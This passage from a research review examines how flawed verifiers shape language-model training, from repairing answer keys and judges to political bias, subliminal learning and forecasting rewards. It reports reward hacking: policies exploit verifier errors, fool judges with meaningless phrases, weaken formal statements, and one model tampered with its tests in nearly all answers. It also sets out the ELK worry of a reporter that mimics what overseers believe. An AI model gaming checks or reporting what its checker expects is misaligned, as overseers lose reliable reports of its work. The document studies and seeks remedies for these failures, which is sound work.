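The model xVerify judges answers far more accurately than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Combining rules with a model improved it by 2.3 points, but training took 25.7% longer.

One reason is that a verifier with a J of 0.90 already delivers 90% of the signal. If its errors are random, raising J to 0.99 speeds up learning by about a tenth, which hardly affects the final score if training is long enough. The policy can also learn to avoid some of the verifier's errors. In the xVerify experiment, it learned to put its answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, so a checker that does badly on a fixed set of awkwardly formatted answers may do well on the answers it receives in training.

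Average accuracy is also a poor measure of exploitable errors. Fixing a single error that the policy would have learned to exploit might raise a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test by only a fraction of a point, yet still prevent a collapse during training. Developers choosing between verifiers should therefore compare policies trained with each one, at least in short runs.

### Repairing keys, tests and judges

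Re-auditing is the only remedy in Gupta and Joshi's survey that worked against wrong answer keys, but it is slow. To correct their 600 database questions, one member of Zhu and Kang's team proposed a fix for each faulty question and a second person checked it, and they repeated this until the fix passed. The corrections produced a gain of 5.7 to 12.1 points, far more than any change of algorithm they tried.

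Test suites are easier to repair because a developer can find the bad ones before training. Gupta and Joshi report that sampling 16 programs per task was enough to predict which Python tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst suites removes about half of the false positives. In another project, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. However, the leaky Python tests had barely affected the policy's accuracy on new tasks, so repairing them may improve the accuracy of the training reward more than it improves the policy.

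Fixing verifiers matters more when one trick can fool them on many tasks. For AI agents that use software tools, hardening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' task success.

Developers usually repair a judge model by collecting the meaningless answers that fool it and fine-tuning it to reject them. In the best test of this, also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42 across ten runs. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a fresh search found new phrases that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might find them too, so the developer would have to keep searching and retraining.

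### Adding more judges

If a single judge is unreliable, a panel that votes may do better. Suppose each judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. With three judges whose errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

With nine such judges, the figure drops to 2%. If all the judges make identical mistakes, it stays at 20% however many there are.

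Real panels fall in between. Suppose that on half of the answers all the judges rely on the same cue and give the same verdict, and on the other half they err independently. The majority vote is then wrong 15.2% of the time with three judges and 11% with nine. Adding more judges can't bring the error rate below 10%, because voting doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how close a real panel comes to independence. Kohli asked nine leading models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the labels of 100 people per item. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

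k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of the errors on those items, a judge labeled something a contradiction when people had not. Some of these items may be ambiguous, since correctness was defined by human opinion, but the common tendency is consistent with a shared bias.

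Models also tend to make the same mistakes when answering questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared origins. Replacing the judges on a panel with stronger ones may therefore make the panel less diverse even as each judge improves.

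Kim and colleagues also used individual models to grade the others. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their answers right whenever they shared its mistake. A policy in training is often weaker than its judge, so the judge may reward the errors they share.

Statistical methods can correct for some of this. *CARE* treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and shared influences, such as a bias toward long answers, and tries to separate them. Gupta and Joshi report that it beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in Kohli's study, better ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy. Combining checks that rely on different evidence, such as a judge model and a program, is more promising.

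### Checking the formal statement as well as the proof

A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right. The most likely source of the errors is the translation.

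A second verifier can check whether the formal statement matches the question. If it caught 91% of the bad translations, as GPT-5.2 did on a set of problems with known errors, only about 14 of the 155 wrong answers in every 1,000 accepted would remain. It would also flag many correct translations, but it could still be worth using to filter rewards, because wrongly rejecting a proof usually does less harm than rewarding an answer to the wrong question.

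If the policy writes both the statement and the proof, and only the proof is checked, it can earn more reward by writing weaker statements. Choosing the statements before training avoids this. Otherwise, the reward must also depend on a check that the statement matches the question, and that check is another verifier the policy may learn to exploit.

### Training a verifier

Developers can also train the verifier's own judgement. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) trains one model to solve problems and to verify its own solutions. When an answer key exists, developers can score a verdict as easily as an answer. Without a key, a critique that names a faulty step gives a second verifier much more to check than a verdict alone, because it can examine that step and decide whether the fault is real. Rewarding the first verifier only for faults that the second confirms should discourage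 it from inventing them, although the second verifier will also make mistakes.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many examples such training needs. In the simplest case, the learner gets random solutions, each labelled as correct or with its first faulty step. It then picks any verifier that fits all the labels from a set H of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier errs on at most a share ε of new solutions if the number of examples is at least

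(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε.

For a million candidates, with ε and δ both 1%, that is about 1,850 examples.

The guarantee covers only solutions of the same kind as the examples. It fails when a solver reacts to the verdicts, as in reinforcement learning. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions, and a solver that can't find the right one keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, the verifier has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 wrong solutions. The solver may also produce solutions unlike any in the examples, which the 1% rate never covered.

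Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal. On most problems, the verifier must accept no faulty solution, whatever the solver tries. When each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of problems needed still grows only with ln |H|. Any step that departs from those solutions must be faulty, so each problem supplies many negative examples. The drawback is that the verifier may reject correct solutions outside the set the learner saw.

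The learner needs far more examples when a problem has many correct solutions and it sees only one of them, chosen at random. A step that departs from that solution may also be correct, so the learner can accept a step only if every candidate verifier that fits the examples accepts it. In general, the number of examples then grows in proportion to |H|, which for a million candidates means on the order of a million examples instead of a few thousand. Most real tasks, from writing essays to writing software, have many correct solutions. These results also assume that the labels are right and that one of the candidates is perfect, so the learner still needs a trusted source of labels.

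Other researchers train the solver instead, rewarding it for solutions that a given verifier can confirm. Balcan and colleagues describe this work on interactive provers as complementary to their own. This training can make good reasoning easier to check, but the solver still learns to produce what a particular verifier accepts, so that verifier must not accept faulty arguments.

### Rationing a trusted check

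A developer may have a trusted check that takes too many resources to use on every answer. Egashira and colleagues tested using such a check only some of the time. In their arithmetic experiments, they used a perfect verifier on some training steps and a faulty one on the rest. When the fault would have caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the fault would have caused a collapse, using it on every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and they had to use it on every second step to prevent one.

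In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the faulty verifier's α still rose to 100%. The policy learned to include the trigger in correct answers. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the policy could learn only from the trusted steps. That explains the delay and suggests that a developer who detects this state could skip the faulty steps to save computation.

Each run had 500 steps with 256 answers per step, so checking every tenth step takes 12,800 trusted verdicts, and checking every second step takes 64,000. A slow program could produce that many, but a panel of experts would struggle to. Fewer may be enough if the developer chooses carefully what to check. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy graded itself except on 20% of the problems, for which it had correct labels. Those labels prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but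 not when they chose them at random.

The policy's internal activity can also show signs of a shortcut. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers found a direction in that activity associated with taking shortcuts, and lowered the advantage of answers that scored high on it. The small model Phi-4-mini then tampered with its tests in 24.9% of answers, down from 99.9%, and solved 12% of problems, up from 1.2%. The method requires access to the model's internals and some idea of the shortcut to look for.

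The table matches each remedy to the error it fits.

| Error | Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors at a steady rate | Correct the reward using α and β, or β alone | Labelled answers to estimate the rates; noisy when J is small | Gains of up to 6.7 points with real reward models; no help against wrong keys |
| Right answers rejected for their format | Second verifier on rejections | 6% more training time for TinyV | 2.6 to 2.8 points, mostly on hard-to-verify answers |
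| Wrong answer keys | Re-audit the keys | Two people per question | 5.7 to 12.1 points in five models |
| Wrong programs that pass weak tests | Repair the worst test suites | 16 sampled programs per task, plus repairs | Removes about half of the false positives; little sign of better policies |
| Meaningless answers that fool a judge model | Retrain the judge on them | Repeated searches for new tricks | Prevented eight collapses; new tricks still worked 8.75% to 31% of the time |
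| One judge's individual mistakes | Panel of judges, preferably using different evidence | One verdict per judge | Nine judges worth 2.18 votes; untested as a reward |
| Valid proof of the wrong statement | Separate comparison with the question | Many false alarms | 91% of known errors caught in one test; untested as a reward |
| Exploitable errors with an unknown trigger | Trusted check on some training steps | 10% to 50% of all answers | Plateaus became delays and collapse stopped, in one arithmetic task |

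## How a verifier's biases pass into the trained model

A model can pick up its verifier's biases without learning to exploit the verifier. If a verifier used to filter training data accepts some true claims more readily than others, the model learns from a skewed selection, even if every claim in it is true.

Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of true claims about famous towns and obscure ones. The verifier accepts 95% of the claims about famous towns but only 80% of those about obscure towns, because it finds less evidence for them. A developer trains a model on the accepted claims, has the model write new claims in the same proportions, filters those with the verifier and trains again. Each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of famous-town claims to obscure-town claims by 95/80, or about 1.19.

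| Rounds of filtering | Famous towns | Obscure towns | True claims the verifier would reject next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 54% | 46% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 70% | 30% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 85% | 15% | 7.3% |

The last column shows β, measured on the model's own output. It falls because the model writes fewer of the claims that the verifier tends to reject, so a developer who tracks only β would think the verifier was getting better. Drawing half of each round's candidates from the original corpus limits the drift, and the share of famous towns then levels off at about 58%.

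An unbiased verifier can accept more claims from one group than from another, because more of that group's claims may be true. Suppose two political parties each make 1,000 claims, and 600 of the first party's are true but only 400 of the second's. A verifier with α = 10% and β = 20% for both parties accepts 520 claims from the first and 380 from the second. Forcing it to accept equal numbers would require different error rates for the two parties. To detect a bias, the developer has to compare α and β between groups, using labels that don't come from the verifier.

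### What repeated filtering converges to

The theory of training on verified synthetic data began with a different worry, that models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, showed that an imperfect verifier can prevent this. They analysed a problem with two possible labels, in which a model supplies the labels and gets a share p of them wrong. A new model trained on the labels that pass the verifier becomes perfectly accurate if

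p < 1 ÷ (1 + α/(1 − β)),

and perfectly wrong if p is above that limit. The condition just says that most of the accepted labels must be right. Without a filter the limit is 50%, and with α = 10% and β = 20% it rises to 89%.

The result assumes unlimited data, independent verdicts and the same error rates for both labels. The last assumption rules out the kind of bias in the towns example. Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model isn't always a better verifier. In their experiment on news summaries, using the newer Llama-3 to select Llama-2's summaries gave worse results than letting Llama-2 select its own.

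In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a biased verifier over many rounds of training. Their verifier accepts any data point close enough to its own estimate of the truth. The model ends up at that estimate, even though they assume that the true value lies within the range the verifier considers possible.

As a simplified example, suppose the true answer is 5 and the verifier accepts anything from 4 to 10. The model's answers scatter around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 2, and the average accepted answer in each round becomes the new estimate. A model that starts at 2 moves to about 5, the true answer, in the first round. But the verifier then rejects more of its low answers than its high ones, so the estimate rises to 6 in the next round and reaches 6.9 after six rounds. It stops moving only at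 7, the middle of the accepted range, where the verifier rejects as many low answers as high ones.

In the full result, the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's estimate after k rounds is at most

ρ²ᵏ × (the initial squared distance) + a noise term,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9, only 12% of the initial squared distance remains after ten rounds. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same place.

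The proof covers linear regression, with inputs chosen so that the directions of the problem stay separate. It also assumes that the verifier never changes and that the model sees no real data after the first round. But developers usually add new human text, which should weaken the verifier's influence. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that language may have no single true model to converge to.

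Their experiments with neural networks show the early gains and the plateau. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. On a distance measure where lower is better, the best model reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped earlier or reversed. The verifier also rejected the harder kinds of digit disproportionately, much like the claims about obscure towns. A small language model's news summaries improved over the first few rounds and then levelled off. Neither experiment tested whether a language model takes on a verifier's opinions.

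### Truthfulness data and political lean

The best-known evidence of a political lean comes from reward models, which score text and so act as verifiers. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, including *TruthfulQA* and a set of school science questions. They removed the political content they found, about 2% of *TruthfulQA* and less than 1% of the others. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. The lean usually grew with model size.

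If the models lean left because the facts support the left on some subjects, the lean should be largest where there is a scientific consensus. The largest lean to the left was instead on labour unions, and the lean on climate change was not clearly different from the baseline. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Many of these positions combine facts with values, and facts about entities or school science cannot settle them.

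Writing style might also explain the left-leaning bias. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, a model might learn to penalise the word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that sees only runs of three words. It reproduced the lean for one dataset, a set of basic facts written by language models, but not for the other three. They did not establish the cause, or whether training for truth produces more of a lean than training for something else. The political statements were also written by a language model and mostly reflect US politics.

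Later work suggests that a reward model's biases may come from the pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Gemma tend to rate "Love" highest, and those built on Llama "Freedom". The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Closing it took around 100,000 preference pairs, and even then models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. The paper measured concern for relationships and for individual achievement, not politics, so it doesn't explain the result for truthfulness data, but it does show that a verifier can have values it didn't learn from its own training data. *What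 Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) also finds that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with the text they were trained on.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, objects to calling the lean a fault. A model trained to be honest will reject false claims about vaccines or the climate, and if one side makes more of those claims, the model will seem to favour the other. This argument is right about the two parties with 600 and 400 true claims. But the argument about harmlessness rests on values. Developers train models to avoid harm and unfairness, and Hagendorff notes that they don't train them to respect loyalty, authority or tradition. One can defend that choice, but any lean it produces isn't towards truth.

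The size of the lean also depends on how one measures it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that cues suggesting a right-leaning questioner moved models' answers about eight times as far as cues suggesting a left-leaning one. This would fit if models tailor their answers to a left-leaning questioner by default. The finding concerns answers to survey questions, so it casts less doubt on the scores a reward model gives to finished statements.

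Judge models may place the political centre differently from people. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges gave a left-leaning reply an average score of +50, a right-leaning reply −62 and a balanced reply +15.5. If a developer used these judges to train a model towards a score of zero, its answers would end up to the right of that balanced reply. Comparing the judges with one another would not reveal the error, since all three made it.

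*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes a clearer case of a biased verifier, a fact-checking system in which Llama 3.1 8B writes passages for and against each claim. The model refused to write passages supporting some claims about Donald Trump but readily wrote passages criticising claims on the same controversial topics. A checker given only evidence against those claims will reject more of them, including true ones.

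### Judges that favour related models

Judge models also favour the style of models related to them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

Two judges compared the same answers, so differences in quality could not explain a disagreement between them. Suppose the student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and the win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than that. Li and colleagues averaged this excess over the two judges in each pair. With Mistral-7B as the student, the result was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both large effects involve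 Gemini, so the bias depends on which models a developer pairs.

Using a different model as the judge helped only if it was distant enough. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess fell to 8.9% with other models from the same series as judges, and to 2.8% with models from older series. The bias was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming, where there is more than one good answer.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' work, but a small classifier was right 82% of the time about which of the three models had taught a student. The judges seem to respond partly to style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style, the excess for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

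A more direct test of bias is to check a judge's mistakes against human verdicts. In one such test, GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from models trained on its own output 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Prompting it to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

Most of these students learned by copying a large model's answers. Li and colleagues also took students trained on human-written answers and trained them further on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of answers. This passed on much less of the judge's bias, with an excess of 5.2% compared with 23.6% for copying. These students had only one round of such training, and the bias could grow over repeated rounds, because the judge would favour answers in its own style each time and the next model would write more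 of them. Using several judges would offer little protection if they already share mistakes.

### Traits that pass through selection

A bias can also pass to a model through data in which no reader would find it. In the original experiment on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained on the lists, often named the owl as its favourite animal.

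Some researchers dispute how robust this effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how a model's parameters can change. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and that it usually weakened when the instructions at test time differed from those in training. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched and 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training.

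Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, think the cause is broader than LoRA. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher told to love cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after the most restricted form of LoRA. But other ways of limiting how much a model changes also strengthened the effect, and so did adding more lists. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got the effect in a small model without LoRA, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LoRA causes it.

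Preferences transfer much more strongly when teacher and student share an origin. When both were the same small model, Tang and colleagues found that 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two started from different parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a verifier unrelated to the model in training, at least when the data are as simple as lists of numbers.

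A verifier usually doesn't write the training data, but selection alone can be enough. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali and colleagues, 2026), the biased model writes nothing. It scores existing pairs of answers, each with one that people preferred, r⁺, and one that they rejected, r⁻. The score is

w = log[π(r⁺ | bias) ÷ π(r⁻ | bias)] − log[π(r⁺) ÷ π(r⁻)],

where π is the probability that the scoring model gives to an answer, with or without the biasing instruction. A pair scores high if the instruction makes the preferred answer relatively more likely. If it doubles the ratio, for example, w is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers keep only the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them, and the student acquires the bias. This method has also worked between model families, probably because ordinary text can contain faint traces of a preference that lists of numbers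 can't.

This is the most worrying of these results for training on verified truth, because the bias is in which statements the verifier accepts. Every accepted statement could be true, and an auditor who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. A good control is a model trained on a random sample of the same size from the same pool. If the model trained on the selected data acquires a trait and the control doesn't, the trait comes from the selection rather than the underlying facts.

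The data in this experiment were chosen to transmit a trait. An ordinary verifier selects for correctness, so any trait it passes on should be weaker. But some standard precautions may not prevent this. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model increased the transfer in their tests of this method.

### Learning to predict the checker

A model might also learn to predict its verifier's opinions and report them instead of the truth. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studies this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned when nobody can check the answer.

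*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the group's main example, in which an AI system guards a diamond with equipment too complicated for people to follow. People have only a camera image as evidence, and a thief could take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the guarding system knows, using correct answers supplied by people.

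Two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A "direct translator" reads the guarding system's internal state and reports whether the diamond is there. A "human simulator" reports what a person looking at the camera image would believe. Their scores differ only on cases that people mislabel, where training favours the simulator. If the camera image fools people in 30 of 1,000 cases, the translator scores 97% against their labels and the simulator scores 100%.

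The researchers discuss about a dozen strategies and find none fully satisfactory. The developers could have an expert stage thefts that fool everyone else and label those cases correctly, which would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates the expert would still pass, and would fail on tricks the expert never thought of. The developers could also favour simpler reporters, since translating one fact should take less work than simulating a person. That stops working if the guarding system represents the world very differently from people, for example as individual atoms, because translation could then be the harder task. Another strategy is to change how the guarding system works and see whether the reporter's answers get worse, as they should if it translates the system's knowledge but not if it simulates a person.

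This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't show that today's models simulate their checkers. The errors that matter are those that follow a pattern, such as when people believe whatever the camera shows or a judge model prefers its own style. A model that simulates its checker can gain from these errors because it can predict them, but it gains almost nothing from random slips.

### When a student outgrows its teacher

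There is evidence on the other side from weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model trained on a weaker model's labels ends up more accurate than those labels. Researchers usually measure this as

share of the gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If a teacher is 60% accurate, a student trained on its labels reaches 75%, and the same student would reach 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

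OpenAI ran the original experiments in 2023, with GPT-4 as the student and much weaker models as teachers. On language tasks, with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5, recovering nearly 80% of the performance gap between teacher and student. This required an extra training term that rewarded the student for confident answers even when they contradicted the teacher. Results were much worse for reward models, which predict which answers people prefer, the task closest to what a judge model does. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap there.

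Recent theoretical work seeks the cause of weak-to-strong generalization in the student's earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect as eliciting features from the student's latent knowledge, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of pretraining. On this view, the teacher's labels mainly identify the task, and the student performs it with abilities it already had.

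This fits the theorem for two labels, in which a model learns to be perfectly accurate from labels that are often wrong. It also suggests when the effect should fail. A student can overcome errors that look like noise to it, but a capable student can learn errors that follow a simple rule, possibly faster than a weak one would. The political lean of reward models grew with model size, which is at least consistent with this. The student's own knowledge also won't correct a misconception that the student and teacher both learned from the same text.

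The theory of repeated retraining and weak-to-strong generalization cover different situations, which is why they seem to conflict. A student that learns once from a weak teacher keeps most of what it knew. With repeated filtering and no new evidence, the student loses a little of what it knew independently of the verifier each round. A developer can reasonably expect a strong model to overcome a verifier's scattered mistakes in a single round of training, but has much less reason to expect it to overcome a consistent bias, especially over many rounds.

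### Who decides what counts as true

If models move towards their verifier's estimate, it matters who chooses the verifier. At present, the choice is mostly made by the companies that train the models, and their stated aims differ. Meta said in 2025 that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and that it wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" (quoted in Hagendorff). xAI has presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" models, and Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus would make Grok the verifier.

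Presenting both sides works well for questions of value but can go wrong on questions of fact. If one party makes more true claims than the other, a verifier can give the two equal weight only by judging the first party's claims more strictly or the other's more leniently.

Governments have also begun to set standards. A US executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes being accurate about history and science and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under ideological neutrality, the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. The order applies only to models the government buys, but it could affect others because a company may not want to train a separate model for one customer.

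China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, required providers to take steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Where people labelled data, providers had to write clear labelling rules and check samples of the labels for accuracy, which is a basic way to measure how reliable a verifier is. The measures also required generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

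Both governments therefore combined a demand for truth with a demand about values, and the two can conflict. A true statement may embarrass a government or support one side of a political argument. If a verifier enforces both demands with a single verdict, it rejects that statement as it would a false one, and the training signal does not distinguish the two rejections. Separate verdicts would at least let a developer see how many true statements are rejected because of the demand about values.

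An official standard also affects more models than a single company's standard does. When companies train against different verifiers, their models make different mistakes, which users may notice by comparing answers. If every company in a country has to satisfy the same verifier, their models will tend to share its errors, and comparing answers will reveal much less. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing how often its test rejects true statements on each side of a disputed topic, using statements labeled by people who disagree about the politics but can agree on the facts.

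## Training on questions that no verifier can settle

Verifiers today cannot settle many questions, such as whether a new drug will cause harm in thirty years or whether eating meat is wrong. The reason differs between questions, and it determines what a developer can use in place of a correct verdict.

### Four kinds of unsettled question

| Kind | Example | What would settle it | What a model can train on |
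|---|---|---|---|
| Open but checkable once answered | Is there a Hadamard matrix of order 668? | An example or a proof | The checker's verdict |
| Settled only by time | Will parliament pass this bill by June? | The event | Outcomes of similar events |
| Open for lack of evidence | How many people died in the Antonine Plague? | New documents or measurements, if any exist | Probabilities based on the evidence there is |
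| Disputed in values or terms | Is eating meat wrong? Is Pluto a planet? | Agreement on values or definitions | An accurate account of the positions |

A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding one is hard, but a program can check a proposed table by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI includes this problem in a collection designed so that a program can check any proposed solution. None of the problems had a known solution when Epoch listed them.

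Many real questions combine several kinds. The answer to "Did closing schools in 2020 do more good than harm?" depends on how closures affected deaths and learning, where the evidence is incomplete, and on how to weigh deaths against lost learning, which no evidence can settle. Splitting the question lets a verifier check some of the parts. A question can also change kind. Whether a drug prevents strokes may be open for lack of evidence, but once someone starts a trial, the question becomes a forecast of the trial's result.

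### Open problems can become solved ones quickly

Between January 2024 and August 2025, a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved. Some of the solutions were already years old, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The 372 included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked highest. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months, by AI alone or by people relying heavily on it.

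Each solution turns an unsettled question into possible training data, but checking takes time. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, and within days the company had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. A developer who immediately trained on the whole release would have included the faulty results. An open problem is also useless as a source of reward until the policy solves it. And the new proofs don't cover questions whose answers no proof checker could verify.

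### What training on checkable questions leaves out

If a developer uses reinforcement learning only on questions with definite, checkable answers, usually in mathematics or code, this training gives the model no direct practice in weighing incomplete evidence or noticing that a question has no agreed answer. The model may even learn to give one firm answer to every question, because that is what earns reward in training.

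Better checks can somewhat widen the range of questions usable for training. Some questions have a known answer that no simple program can recognise because people can word it in many ways. For these, Gupta and Joshi describe methods that drop the checker and instead reward the policy according to the probability it gives to a reference answer, which someone still has to supply. On general questions, one such reward ranked right answers above wrong ones about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one.

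For everything else, the developer has to hope that skill carries over. The evidence on this is thin, partly because most of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey train on mathematics. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at general agentic tasks, but both did about as well as chance at predicting the researcher's preference.

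Results in forecasting are more encouraging. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made better forecasts than a much smaller open model, so some general skill probably did carry over. But after training on forecasts, the small model overtook o1. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on checkable questions, because the companies also trained these models in other ways. Together they suggest that general ability helps but doesn't replace practice on the kind of question the model will face.

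Damage can also spread. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training a small Llama model with a noisy verifier and no correction lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Rewarding forecasts after the event

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and later added 100,000 questions that a program had generated. For each Polymarket question they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability p, and once the outcome y was known (1 for yes, 0 for no), its reward was

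−(p − y)².

This reward is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true one. The outcome reliably shows whether the event happened, but it is a noisy measure of the forecast's quality, since someone who correctly gives an event an 80% chance will look wrong one time in five.

Standard GRPO handles this noise badly. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the policy writes two forecasts, 0% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast scores slightly better (0 against −0.01). If it does happen, the 0% forecast scores much worse (−1 against −0.81). Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1, which removes the difference in their size. The 0% forecast scores higher nine times out of ten, so its average advantage is +0.8. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.005, and training correctly favours 10%.

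The experiment showed the same problem. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division reduced this to 7.9%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text, which made it rarer but didn't eliminate it.

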